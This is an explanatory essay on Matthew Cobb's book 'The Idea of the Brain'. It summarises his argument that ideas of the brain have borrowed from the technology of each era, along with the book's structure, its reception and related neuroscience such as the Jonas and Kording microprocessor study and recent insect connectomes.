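# Matthew Cobb's "The Idea of the Brain" (2020): argument, structure and reception

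## The book, its author and its main claim

*The Idea of the Brain* is a history of brain science for general readers by the British zoologist Matthew Cobb. It covers attempts to explain what brains do, from antiquity, when many thinkers placed thought in the heart, to the laboratory research of the late 2010s. Throughout the book, Cobb argues that people have understood the brain by comparing it to the most impressive technology of their own time (hydraulic statues and clockwork, then telegraphs, telephone exchanges and computers), and that each comparison both helped and misled them.

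Profile Books published the book in the UK on 12 March 2020 as *The Idea of the Brain: A History*. Basic Books published it in the US on 21 April 2020 as *The Idea of the Brain: The Past and Future of Neuroscience*. The Guardian had already run an edited extract on 27 February, under the headline "Why your brain is not a computer". The American biologist Jerry Coyne, who had read the book in proof, recommended it on his blog the same day. The Guardian's headline is blunter than the book. In the introduction, Cobb writes that the brain is not a computer but adds a concession in the same sentence.

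Cobb is professor emeritus at the University of Manchester, where he studied the sense of smell in fruit fly maggots. According to his staff page, he took a psychology degree at Sheffield and wrote a doctorate on the mating behaviour of seven species of fruit fly. His first job, in London, involved getting twins drunk, and it convinced him that he did not want to do research on human beings. He moved to France in 1984, where he began studying maggots and the history of science, and came to Manchester in 2002. Maggots appeal to experimenters because they have so few parts. A maggot has 21 smell cells, compared with about four million in a human nose, and Cobb could use genetic methods to produce a maggot with just one.

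In *Introduzione*, the introduction to the Italian edition, Cobb says he wanted to explore the many ways people have thought about what brains do, rather than write a history of neuroscience, anatomy, psychology or the study of consciousness. He emphasises experimental evidence, which he draws from humans and other animals, including non-mammals. He would rather researchers first understand the tiny brains of worms and maggots and then apply the lessons to larger ones, whereas some of his colleagues hope that new mathematics will make sense of the human brain's connections.

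### The three parts

The catalogue record for Cobb's *The idea of the brain* (2020) lists fifteen numbered chapters and an unnumbered closing chapter. For most chapters, the contents list of the French translation, *Une brève histoire du cerveau*, also gives the period covered.

| Part | Chapter | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 1. Heart | Prehistory to the 17th century |
| | 2. Forces | 17th and 18th centuries |
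| | 3. Electricity | No period listed |
| | 4. Function | 19th century |
| | 5. Evolution | 19th century |
| | 6. Inhibition | 19th century |
| | 7. Neurons | 19th and 20th centuries |
| | 8. Machines | 1900 to 1930 |
| | 9. Control | 1930 to 1950 |
| Present | 10. Memory; 11. Circuits; 12. Computers; 13. Chemistry; 14. Localisation; 15. Consciousness | 1950 to the present, in each chapter |
| Future | One unnumbered chapter | After 2020 |

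"Past" is roughly chronological and makes the historical case. The six chapters of "Present" run in parallel, each starting at 1950. Cobb told Kalb, in *Q&A with Matthew Cobb* (2020), that he treats these seventy years as a single period because scientists have used one metaphor throughout, the brain as some kind of computer.

He also told Kalb that he first planned a straightforward chronological account in which the metaphors were not central. They emerged while he was struggling with the material and looking for a theme to hold it together, so he did not start with a thesis about technology and then collect cases to prove it. But once he had the theme, it determined the book's structure, including the division at 1950. A historian who cared most about instruments or drugs would probably have chosen a different date.

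"Future" is short, and the book covers the future less than its American subtitle suggests. Cobb calls the section very much a personal view and expected many colleagues to dispute it. The section's brevity explains why reviewers describe the book's shape differently. American Scientist's *Making Sense of the Brain* (2020) calls the history up to 1950 the "first half" and notes that the third part is a single chapter. Cobb, talking to Kalb, called the chapters on the present "the second half".

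### Neurons, synapses and metaphors

A neuron is a nerve cell, the basic unit of the brain and nerves. A typical neuron has fine branches that receive signals, a cell body, and a single long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The signal in the axon is a brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulse. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next, usually by releasing a chemical. Cobb gives estimates of some 90 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses in the human brain, and Campbell repeats them in a May 2020 review, also titled *The Idea of the Brain*.

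Cobb uses "metaphor" to mean a description of the brain as if it were some other, more familiar thing, which researchers take seriously enough to let it guide their work. Someone who pictures the brain as a telephone exchange, for example, expects to find lines, switches and rerouting, and designs experiments to look for them. The computer metaphor describes the brain as if it were a computer, with inputs, processing, storage and outputs. Some scientists and philosophers go further and hold that the brain is a computer, because it computes, in the same way that the heart is a pump. Cobb rejects this literal computational view, while American Scientist's reviewer defends it.

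### The argument in five steps

Cobb does not number his argument, but it falls into five steps.

1. **Ideas of the brain have borrowed from the technology of the day.** In 1665 the Danish anatomist Nicolaus Steno proposed treating the brain as a machine and taking it apart. Researchers have done so ever since, Cobb writes, but "machine" has meant different things. In Steno's day it meant hydraulics or clockwork. In the nineteenth century the brain became a telegraph network and later, once anatomists had identified neurons and synapses, a telephone exchange. Since the 1950s the ruling concepts have come from computing: feedback loops, information, codes.

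2. **The borrowing suggests experiments and explanations.** Each layer of metaphor, in Cobb's account, added something to understanding, because it let scientists try new experiments and read old results in a new way. A metaphor can do this even when it is wrong. If nerves work by hydraulic pressure, a cut nerve ought to spurt, and seventeenth-century experimenters cut frogs' nerves and found that no liquid came out.

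3. **The borrowing also hides what does not fit.** Cobb's example is the picture of the brain as a machine that waits for inputs and processes them. People who think in this way forget that the brain is an active organ, that it belongs to a body acting in the world, and that evolution shaped it. In a conversation with the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2025), in *Why has the brain always been our hardest puzzle?*, he compared a metaphor to a frame, which gives people something to hang their findings on and also stops them seeing past its edge.

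4. **At some point the limits outweigh the help.** Nobody now explains the brain by clockwork, and the telegraph comparison faded in the late nineteenth century. The telephone exchange ran into trouble when biologists learned how neurons actually signal to one another. "Biological discovery was outstripping the dominant technological metaphor," Cobb writes, in a passage that Undark (2020) quotes.

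5. **The present dispute suggests that the computer metaphor may be nearing that point.** Some neuroscientists now question basic assumptions, among them the idea that networks of neurons represent the outside world by means of a code. Laboratories produce enormous amounts of data and nobody is sure what it all means. Cobb takes the quarrel itself as a sign. He also says, in the Guardian extract, that there is no agreement that the moment has come, and that it is unclear what would replace the metaphor.

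Cobb states the last step cautiously. The computer metaphor "may be reaching its limits", according to an English text on the website of the German testing company TÜV SÜD that closely follows the introduction. The same text allows that work on artificial intelligence and neural networks, partly inspired by brains, might instead feed back into neuroscience and revive the metaphor. Cobb's response is "Perhaps", but he doubts it because leading researchers in the field admit that they do not know how their own programs do what they do. He says that if he had the slightest idea what the next metaphor would be, he would be very wealthy. He made much the same joke to Eagleman five years later, though by then he was readier to allow that the stagnation he had described in 2020 might be ending.

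According to *Peak Brain* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Cobb traces influence in both directions between machines and theories of the brain, and warns against reading the first step as a simple law in which a new machine appears and a new theory follows. The introduction describes the most recent borrowing as concepts bursting into biology from computing, but a Kirkus review misquotes the sentence with the two fields reversed.

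The historical part of Cobb's argument rests on cases with specific dates, which the next section goes through. His forecast about the computer metaphor is weaker, because he offers no test by which a researcher in 2020 could tell a metaphor close to its end from one that was only temporarily unproductive. A long dispute also doesn't always mean that an idea will be abandoned. In his introduction, Cobb describes the very long argument over localisation, the idea that particular mental functions belong to particular places in the brain. He concludes that this idea has repeatedly become fuzzier but has never quite been overturned, and the same could happen to the computer metaphor.

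### Two claims that Cobb does not make

In the introduction, Cobb describes brains as representing stimuli, predicting how those stimuli might change, and organising the body's response. He does not claim that brains process no information at all, as the Guardian's headline might suggest. He grants that many of the functions scientists have identified in the brain involve some form of computation, but adds that scientists thoroughly understand only a few examples and that some of the most brilliant theories of what the brain computes turned out to be wrong. He does deny that the brain is the same kind of device as a computer, because brains are not digital, nobody designed them, and even the simplest animal brain is unlike any computer that people have built or can yet envisage. Yet he also concedes, as the headline does not, that the brain "is more like a computer than it is like a clock",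 which would make the computer the best metaphor so far.

Cobb and his opponents therefore disagree less than the headline suggests. Someone who uses "computer" to mean anything that computes could accept nearly every factual statement in that paragraph and still call the brain a computer. Part of the later dispute is about how broadly to define the word.

The other claim is that science could drop metaphor and simply look at the brain. Shane O'Mara, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, comes close to attributing this claim to the book in his review, *The Idea of the Brain* (2020). He thinks Cobb's greater lesson is that researchers should spend more time on the brain as it is, and less on seeing it through whatever analogy is handy or fashionable. This is sound advice, and it fits Cobb's interest in maggots. But Cobb told Kalb that he wanted to provoke thought about "what kind of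 new metaphors we need", and Science News, in *‘The Idea of the Brain’ explores the evolution of neuroscience*, reports him as saying that metaphors clarify thought and that scientists would do well to consider what might come after the computer. The book's final paragraph lists ways in which understanding might advance, including that some unimagined technology will supply "a radical new metaphor for the brain". The list also includes, as one possibility among many, that brains have no overall logic and that scientists will have to make do with separate explanations of each small part.

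Reviewers have sometimes reduced Cobb's history of brain metaphors to a story of failure. In an admiring review of *The Idea of the Brain* (2020), Thony Christie says that Cobb shows how all the early analogies failed, but adds that the process also produced sound knowledge, such as the role of electricity in the nervous system. Cobb himself emphasizes the knowledge gained. If the old metaphors had only misled people, their history would be a reason to give up metaphors, and he does not draw that conclusion.

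### Cobb's materialism

Cobb denies that the brain is a computer, but he is a materialist who assumes that minds are wholly a matter of physical brains. He writes in the introduction that no disembodied person floats in the head watching the activity, however strongly people may feel otherwise, and that there are only neurons, their connections and the chemicals that move among them. Campbell quotes his bluntest statement of this view, that "there is no evidence for anything immaterial in our heads", and Cobb extends the point to every other species.

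Cobb is equally impatient with panpsychism, the view that all matter, or every living thing, is conscious to some degree. He says it has the advantage of needing no specific explanation of the human or animal mind, but that it explains nothing. He acknowledges that the materialist's own task looks hard, citing the Cambridge neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who admitted in 1972 that he found it difficult even to imagine a scientific explanation of the subjective side of perception. Cobb thinks this difficulty reflects the limits of present imagination and is no reason to look outside science.

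Cobb doubts the computer metaphor for biological reasons. Brains evolved over more than five hundred million years, so he sees little reason to expect them to work like machines that people build. As a materialist, he holds that the mind must have a physical explanation, but materialism does not itself provide one. He told Kalb that he did not expect anyone to explain in his lifetime how consciousness emerges from the human brain, and that an explanation was probably centuries away.

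## How the book tells the history of brain metaphors up to 1950

### The heart, the brain and Galen's animals

For most of recorded history, people in most cultures believed they thought with their hearts. Cobb begins with the about 4,000-year-old *Epic of Gilgamesh*, which places emotion in the heart, and the Sanskrit hymns of the *Rig-Veda*, which place thought there too. He thinks the belief lasted because it matched experience. The heart changes pace with fear, anger or desire, so it seems to be where feeling happens, just as the Sun seems to circle the Earth.

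Evidence for the brain's role in movement, thought and feeling came from injuries and dissection. An ancient Egyptian medical text, the Edwin Smith papyrus, records that damage to one side of the brain can paralyse the opposite side of the body, but the Egyptians still placed the soul in the heart. In the fifth century BC Alcmaeon, a Greek from southern Italy, reportedly said that narrow tubes connect the eyes to the brain and that the brain is the centre of intelligence. Around 400 BC a treatise on epilepsy from the medical school of Kos, whose most famous member was Hippocrates, attributed joy, grief and pain to the brain.

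Aristotle disagreed. He wrote that "all sensation plainly have their source in the heart" (quoted in American Scientist), and he thought that the brain cooled the blood. In *The mysteries of the brain*, the neurosurgeon Henry Marsh (2020) describes how the Greek physician Galen contradicted Aristotle in the second century AD by experimenting on living animals. An animal kept squealing when Galen squeezed its exposed heart but stopped when he squeezed its brain. Galen compared the two organs directly, without likening either to a machine. His experiment did not settle the matter. Tommy Blanchard's 2026 essay, also titled *The Idea of the Brain*, dates general agreement among European intellectuals to the early seventeenth century.

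Galen explained movement by animal spirits, a fluid or vapour that people once believed ran through the nerves and moved the muscles. Cobb told Eagleman that Greek theories of *pneuma* (air or wind) reflected the most advanced technology of the time, wind power for ships. This is one of his weaker cases, because anyone who has seen someone stop breathing and die has a reason to connect air with life. Neither Galen nor his followers said what the spirits were made of, and the idea led to no important discovery in some 1,500 years.

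### Descartes and the hydraulic nerve

In the 1620s the French philosopher René Descartes saw statues in a Parisian park that moved by water pressure, including a Hercules that hit a dragon with his club. In a treatise written by the early 1630s and published in 1662, after his death, Descartes proposed that nerves and muscles work the same way as the statues. Riskin (2019) argues in *Machines in the Garden* that the real machines then spreading across Europe shaped even Descartes's division between a mechanical body and a thinking self.

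Descartes' best-known example is a person whose foot is too close to a fire:

1. Fast-moving particles from the fire push against the skin of the foot.
2. The skin pulls a thin thread that runs inside the nerve up to the brain.
3. The thread opens a pore in the wall of a cavity in the brain.
4. Animal spirits flow out of the cavity, through the pore and down the nerve to the leg.
5. The spirits fill the muscles, which swell, shorten and pull the foot away.

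In Descartes' account, the foot moves without anyone deciding to move it, and this was the first clear description of a reflex. American Scientist's reviewer finds it unclear whether Descartes' spirits were physical or supernatural. But Descartes compared them to a liquid, a wind or a very fine flame, and because he treated them as something under pressure, other people could test his theory. It implied that a muscle with no connection to the brain should not contract, because nothing can flow into it, and that a contracting muscle should take up more space.

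The Dutch naturalist Jan Swammerdam tested both. In Paris in 1664 he cut the heart out of a living frog, which kept swimming until he also removed its brain. This agreed with Descartes. But when Swammerdam stroked the cut ends of the nerves with his scalpel, the muscles contracted without any connection to the brain. He later sealed a frog's thigh muscle in a glass syringe with a drop of water in the tip. The drop would have risen if the muscle had swelled, but it hardly moved. With a frog's heart the effect was larger, and the drop sank. He wrongly trusted this result over the other, though the contracting heart had probably just squeezed some trapped air. Both results contradicted the idea that muscles contract by filling with spirits.

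In place of animal spirits, Swammerdam suggested that the signal might resemble the vibration that runs along a plank when someone taps one end, but as Cobb notes in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* (2021), he could not say how this would work. Physicians, including some who knew about the experiments, went on invoking animal spirits well into the eighteenth century.

### Steno's machine and Leibniz's mill

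Nicolaus Steno, a friend of Swammerdam's, gave his lecture on the brain in 1665 and published it in 1669. Andrault (2018), in *Human Brain and Human Mind*, shows that Steno spent much of it rebutting earlier theories. Descartes had claimed that the soul met the body in the pineal gland, a small structure deep in the brain, which he thought could lean in different directions and so steer the spirits. Steno argued from dissection that the gland does not hang free among the brain's cavities and could not lean over without breaking. He was just as critical of the English physician Thomas Willis, who had assigned imagination to the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres between the two halves of the brain, and memory to the outer grey layer. Steno replied that anatomists knew so little about the corpus callosum that a clever person could say anything about it.

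His alternative was to take the brain apart like a machine and find out what the pieces do alone and together. He did not say what kind of machine it was. He declined to explain what the parts were for, because nobody can explain a machine's movements without knowing how its parts are made. His practical proposals were a circular saw for opening skulls, drugs to soften the bone, and more work on animals and diseased brains.

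Cobb treats Steno's lecture as the start of modern brain science, but it is an odd first case for a history of technological metaphors, because comparing the brain to a machine gave Steno a method but no theory. Willis, by contrast, used what he knew of machines to guess at functions he could not observe. Andrault points out that Descartes' readers also used the machine analogy to defend contradictory views on whether anatomy was worth doing.

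The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz made an early objection to all such comparisons in 1714 (Cobb's article gives 1712). He imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as if into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing against one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something simple, with no parts, and not to a machine.

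If Leibniz's argument works against cogs, it works equally well against telegraphs and computers. Blanchard thinks it proves too much. A visitor who knew nothing about computing and walked around inside an enormous computer would see wires and magnets and have no idea which program was running, yet the program is not something extra that the machine contains. Undark's reviewer was disappointed that Cobb leaves out the many replies to Leibniz, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that consciousness might come from the way the parts are organised.

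Cobb draws a more modest conclusion from Leibniz's mill, that describing the parts does not explain how the whole works. In his 2021 article he quotes the Yale physicist Roland Meyerott, who argued in 1946 that even a perfect wiring diagram of an animal's nerves would not explain how the animal locates what it sees. Researchers would also need a theory of what the units do. A materialist can accept this without accepting the rest of Leibniz's argument.

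### Frogs, batteries and telegraphs

By the mid-eighteenth century, experimenters could produce static electricity and store it in jars, and they knew that a shock to a frog's nerve made the muscle contract. But acid had the same effect, as Cobb explained to Eagleman, so electricity might have been just another irritant. Late in the century, the Italian physician Luigi Galvani dissected a frog on the same bench as an electrical machine and found by accident that the muscles responded to it. He reasoned that the body's own signal was probably electrical too.

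Alessandro Volta then used biology as a model for technology. He imitated the layered organ of electric fish with a stack of metal and wet cardboard, which produced a steady current and was the first battery. Experimenters used it to make the eyes of dead cattle roll and, in London, to make the arms of a newly hanged murderer flail. Cobb says such demonstrations convinced people that electricity was an organising principle in nerves. Better evidence came in 1848, when Emil du Bois-Reymond measured a nerve's own current with a sensitive meter. A few years later Hermann von Helmholtz timed the nerve signal at about 27 metres per second, or roughly 100 kilometres an hour, far slower than a signal in a telegraph wire.

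Unlike hydraulics, electricity is something nerves really use. The new devices served as metaphors for the nerve, and physiologists also used them to stimulate and measure it.

People could still take the metaphor too far. In 1849 the English inventor Alfred Smee proposed that the brain consists of hundreds of thousands of tiny batteries, each connected to a different part of the body, and that desire and consciousness come from their combinations. He designed a thinking machine out of metal plates and hinges. Cobb has tried to work out what it was supposed to do and told Eagleman that Smee was "basically bonkers". Smee had a better idea in engineering, where he saw no reason why a view of St Paul's Cathedral should not travel from London to Edinburgh through tubes, as an image travels along the nerves from the eye.

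Smee also believed that the nervous system was literally a telegraph. Telegraph networks had appeared in the late 1830s, and people soon compared them to nervous systems too, with London as the country's brain, taking in reports from the provinces and sending out orders. People began to describe nerves as carrying "intelligence" or information, where earlier writers had talked about pressure.

In 1863 Helmholtz used the telegraph to argue that all nerves carry one kind of signal, and that the difference between seeing and hearing arises when the brain interprets it. His teacher Johannes Müller had held that each type of sensory nerve has its own specific energy. Helmholtz pointed out that the same kind of telegraph wire can ring a bell, explode a mine or move a magnet, depending on what is attached to the end. The comparison showed how identical signals could have very different effects,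 but it did not prove that nerves work this way.

The main weakness of the telegraph metaphor was that telegraph lines are fixed. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal complained in 1894 that a grid of telegraph wires is "something rigid, immutable", whereas people can improve their minds through exercise. Cobb dates the end of the metaphor loosely. He writes in his introduction that it collapsed in the 1870s, but Cajal was still using telegraph terms twenty years later, and in 1922 the Harvard psychologist Leonard Troland called vision an "extremely intricate telegraphic system" and urged researchers to work out its wiring diagram.

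### The telephone exchange and the nerve code

In an early telephone exchange, an operator at a switchboard plugged a cable into the line the caller asked for, so any line could reach any other. As a model of the brain, the exchange offered the flexibility that Cajal had found lacking in the telegraph, because one stimulus could lead to different actions on different occasions. The French philosopher Henri Bergson wrote that the brain was no more than a central exchange, whose "office is to allow communication, or to delay it".

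In the 2021 article, Cobb objects that a switchboard does not contain even a simple feedback loop. An exchange also needs an operator to decide which line to connect, and how that decision is made is much of what a theory of the brain ought to explain.

The Cambridge physiologist Edgar Adrian was the first person to record from a single neuron. In an experiment that Cobb described to Eagleman, Adrian attached increasing weights to a frog's muscle and recorded from a nerve cell that responds to stretching. Each electrical pulse was all or nothing, but the cell fired more often when the weight was heavier, so its firing rate signalled the strength of the stretch. Adrian described this experimental result as a code that carried information, borrowing the terms from telecommunications.

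### Bumps, brain damage and separate cells

Phrenology was the belief that bumps on the skull reveal the size of the brain organs beneath them, each responsible for a trait, often a moral one. It became popular in the nineteenth century, and both Queen Victoria and Karl Marx took an interest. It was wrong, because the skull is thick and its bumps do not match the shape of the brain, but phrenologists had raised the possibility of localisation, the idea that different parts of the brain have different functions.

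French scientists resisted this, partly because Descartes had taught that the mind is a unity. Around 1860 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brains of patients who had lost their speech after a stroke and found damage at the front of the left side. Patients who had died with their speech intact did not have this damage. According to Cobb, Broca was unhappy with the result but had to accept it because of the data. Because Broca compared the two groups, his evidence is much stronger than the more famous case of Phineas Gage, the American railway worker who became "fitful, irreverent" after an iron rod went through the front of his head in 1848.

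Even good evidence from brain damage shows only that a function needs a certain area, which may be just one part of a larger network. Eagleman gives the example of an airport, where a bomb on the runway stops every flight even though the runway is only part of the airport.

The neuron doctrine, the finding that separate cells make up the nervous system, also came from looking at tissue. Camillo Golgi invented a stain that darkened only a few cells at a time, making their complete shapes visible under a microscope. Cajal used it to argue that each neuron is a separate unit. American Scientist credits the two men together, but Golgi rejected the doctrine and continued to believe in a continuous network of fibres. The magazine's reviewer is right that the doctrine means nerves are "neither hollow tubes nor wires".

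Cajal then explained his discovery in telegraph terms. He wrote that a neuron has one apparatus for receiving currents, another for transmitting them and a third for distributing them, and that current passes between cells as it does between two spliced telegraph wires. The comparison helped his audience, but he could have described his drawings without it.

### McCulloch, Pitts and von Neumann

In 1943 the neurologist Warren McCulloch and the self-taught logic prodigy Walter Pitts published a theory of neurons as logic circuits. In their model a neuron is either firing (1) or silent (0). It adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold.

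Suppose that neuron A fires when something moves and neuron B fires when something is small, and that both connect to neuron C. With a threshold written as θ, C fires when

$$x_A + x_B \ge \theta$$

| A (moving) | B (small) | Total | C, if θ = 2 | C, if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | silent | fires |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | silent | fires |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | fires | fires |

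With a threshold of 2, C fires only if both inputs fire, so it detects things that are small *and* moving, which would help a frog catch flies. With a threshold of 1, C computes *or*. If B instead blocks C from firing, C computes "A and *not* B". A large enough network of such units can evaluate any statement built from *and*, *or* and *not*.

Cobb calls the theory "influential but mistaken", since real nervous systems are not wired this way. Adrian's frog experiments had already shown part of the problem, because the nerve signalled by how often it fired over a period of time, while a unit in the model registers only whether its inputs are firing at one moment.

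McCulloch and Pitts's work mostly influenced engineering. Cobb told Eagleman that when the mathematician John von Neumann asked the US government for money to build a computer in 1945, von Neumann promised a machine like the brain, and thought he could deliver one because McCulloch and Pitts had shown how brains are wired. Marsh likewise says that their work affected von Neumann's computers more than it affected neuroscience. Cobb goes further and says that every computer in the world uses the resulting design. This overstates biology's role, because Claude Shannon had shown in the late 1930s that electrical switches could carry out the same logic, and engineers could have arrived at the design without any biology. Von Neumann later realized that real nervous systems were far more complicated than the model, and that neurons did not always behave like on-off switches.

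In 1949, McCulloch proposed treating the anatomy of the nervous system "as if it were a wiring diagram". In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, he applied the same law to "brains, or computing machines": information cannot increase when it passes through them.

### Lashley's complaint, and whether technology drove the ideas

In 1951 the American psychologist Karl Lashley objected to the whole tradition of brain metaphors. He said that Descartes had based his theory on hydraulic figures in the royal gardens, and that telephone theories, electrical field theories and now theories based on computing machines had followed. He thought researchers would learn more from studying the brain itself, and behaviour, than from far-fetched physical analogies. Beach (1961), in *Karl Spencer Lashley*, calls him a theorist who "specialized in disproving theories, including his own". Lashley's experiments also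 gave him reason to doubt the telephone comparison. When he removed parts of animals' brains, the loss of memory depended on how much tissue he destroyed, whereas cutting a line in a telephone exchange should cut off one particular connection.

Much of Cobb's history supports Lashley's view that studying the brain itself is more likely to reveal how it works than comparing it to physical devices. Galen, Broca and Cajal made their discoveries by damaging, dissecting or staining nervous tissue. O'Mara recounts that the sixteenth-century anatomist Andreas Vesalius dissected the brains of sheep, dogs, monkeys and birds and found the same structure as in humans. In the nineteenth century Thomas Henry Huxley, with Darwin's theory in mind rather than a machine analogy, compared the brains of humans and apes and found them very similar.

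Lashley was too hard on Descartes, though. Swammerdam had reason to measure the volume of a muscle only because Descartes had described nerves as pipes, and this is the clearest case of a technology changing a theory and leading directly to an experiment. McCulloch and Pitts's logic changed theories too. Helmholtz's telegraph comparison is a borderline case, since he presented it as one that people had often made before. Bergson, and Cajal in his work on the neuron, mainly took vocabulary from the new technology.

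The claim that people compare the brain to the latest technology is also hard to falsify. In 1940 the English physiologist Charles Sherrington described the waking brain as an "enchanted loom", although looms were an old technology. Yet Flora Lysen argues that new model-making techniques and new questions about how to make brain activity visible shaped even this image. If a comparison with an old machine can count as evidence of new technology's influence, almost any comparison can. Cobb's own claim is looser, since he allows that biology can also influence technology. Two of his best examples, Volta's battery and von Neumann's computer, are machines that their inventors modelled on animals.

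## What the book says about neuroscience since 1950 and about its future

Cobb opens the second part of the book by claiming that "no major conceptual innovation has been made in our overall understanding" of the brain for over half a century. American Scientist's reviewer agreed, but could think of neuroscientists who would object. Cobb accepts that research has advanced. Experimenters can make a mouse remember a smell it has never encountered, and paralysed people can move a robotic arm by thinking. But he complains that researchers fit such results into old ideas. In a passage that Campbell quotes, he writes that "we still think about brains in the way our scientific grandparents did".

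Memory, the subject of the first chapter in this part, illustrates his point. Studies of sea slugs have shown that learning strengthens or weakens synapses, but the psychologist Donald Hebb had already proposed something like this in 1949. Nobody can yet say which synapses hold a particular memory, or whether it has a single location. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield could bring back vivid memories by stimulating certain spots in patients' brains, which suggests that memories are stored in specific places, but Lashley's experiments on animals suggest otherwise. The chemistry chapter is gloomier. Science News quotes Cobb's view that understanding of how antidepressants work is "virtually non-existent".

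Cobb thinks people expect too much of brain scanning. Functional MRI, the usual method, measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neurons' activity. The psychiatrist John Kelly (2020), in a review also titled *The Idea of the Brain*, repeats Cobb's figure that one voxel, the smallest unit of a scan, covers about 100,000 neurons. A zebrafish larva has about that many in total. A scan can show that a region is more active when someone reads, but not what the neurons in it are doing.

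Cobb also cites a notorious study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity. A scan involves thousands of statistical tests, so some will come out positive by chance. Researchers can fix this with more careful analysis. Voxel size is a more serious problem, because no statistical correction can recover the activity of single neurons from a voxel's average.

### The case against the computer metaphor

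A transistor in a digital computer is either on or off, whereas neurons respond by degrees. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Cobb gave the example of a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that signals only how far the body has stretched, firing more as the maggot stretches further. Cobb also cites the neuroscientist Larry Abbott, who looked for the brain's switches in a 2006 essay. Some synapses can block activity by making the next neuron unresponsive, but Cobb says this is relatively rare. Neurons also release slow-acting hormones from anywhere on their surface, not only at synapses, and these can reorganise how parts of the nervous system work.

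This is good evidence that brains are not digital computers. But engineers have also built analogue computers, which work with continuously varying quantities, so the evidence does not rule out that brains are computers of another kind.

Cobb next argues that brains, unlike computers, do not have software separate from their hardware. He calls brains "wetware", in which an activity cannot be separated from where it happens. For example, a child's brain physically changes when the child learns that 7 × 9 = 63. Saving a file also physically changes a computer, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. But anyone can copy the file to another computer, and nobody knows how to do that with a memory.

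The French neuroscientist Romain Brette criticises the idea of a neural code, the supposed system by which patterns of nerve activity stand for things in the world. According to Cobb, more than 11,000 papers on the subject appeared in the decade before his book. Brette's objection is that researchers slide between two meanings of "code":

- In the technical sense, there is a reliable link between a stimulus and a neuron's activity. Adrian found such a link when he hung weights on a frog's muscle.
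- In the representational sense, the activity stands for the stimulus, and some other part of the brain reads it.

Adrian knew how heavy the weights were, so he could match them to the firing rate. The rest of the frog's nervous system receives only the firing, and a further experiment is needed to show that it uses the rate as a measure of stretch. Cobb says that researchers rarely even explain how the "downstream structures" are supposed to read such signals.

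Cobb also draws on the Hungarian neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who argues in *The Brain from Inside Out* that the brain constructs information by actively testing possibilities, rather than passively taking in stimuli and encoding them. This is a fair criticism of experiments that study sensory neurons without looking at what the animal does. It is a weaker argument against comparing the brain to a computer, because a computer can control a robot that acts on its surroundings. Cobb accepts that brains represent things, so he doesn't go as far as Brette or Buzsáki.

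### Two neuroscientists study a computer chip

Some researchers, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, want to reverse engineer the brain, working out how it functions from its parts and their connections. Francis Crick, who co-discovered DNA's structure, thought in 1989 that this would fail because evolution had left the brain without an overall logic.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience's methods on a device that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. This gave Jonas and Kording a perfect connectome and a simulation accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated the games as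 the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each.

To imitate brain damage, they disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this had no effect, for 1,560 it stopped all three games, for 200 it stopped two, and for 186 it stopped only one. (These published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors in the last group perform simple operations such as addition, and none is specialised for a game, but someone who found such a group in a brain might conclude that the brain had a *Donkey Kong* centre.

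Their other methods had similar results:

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Comparing activity with screen brightness | Some transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting it |
| Averaging activity over an area | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
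| Using one area's past activity to predict another's | Some real influences between parts | Other real influences |
| Finding patterns shared by all transistors | The chip's clock and its read-write signal | How the chip processes information |

The brightness result illustrates Brette's objection. By the usual standards those transistors "code for" brightness, but the chip does not use them that way.

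Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, and they admit that they only started the games and did not play them. But they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain. Cobb rightly concludes from the experiment that present tools would be inadequate even if brains had a logical design. But the experiment doesn't show that the brain is no computer, because the methods failed on a processor, which is a computer. It also weakens one possible argument against the computer metaphor. If neuroscientists fail to find a computer's organisation in the brain, that may only be because their methods can't detect it.

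### Lobsters, maggots and flies

Cobb would rather start with small nervous systems, though even these are hard to understand. The American neuroscientist Eve Marder has spent much of her career studying a few dozen neurons that make a lobster's stomach grind rhythmically. Marsh repeats what Cobb calls the "brutal fact" that a complete map of this circuit does not fully explain what it does. Cobb adds that nobody can predict the effect of changing one component. He thinks it will take 50 years to understand a maggot's brain.

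The map of the maggot's brain came much sooner. Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023), in *The connectome of an insect brain*, traced 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. They could not attach a quarter of the brain's synaptic sites to a neuron, mostly because these sites were on small broken-off fragments. About a quarter of the synapses ran from one axon to another, rather than from an axon to the next cell's receiving branches as in the textbook picture, and the brain had many loops. Winding and colleagues compared some of the brain's features to the latest deep learning systems, as Cobb's history would lead one to expect. They offered the map as a basis for further work, not as an explanation of the maggot, and Cobb's 50 years run until about 2070.

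In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports about 50 million synapses. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) mapped a male's brain and nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Their 2025 preprint reports that this map has 166,691 neurons in total, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe it as the largest brain map to date.

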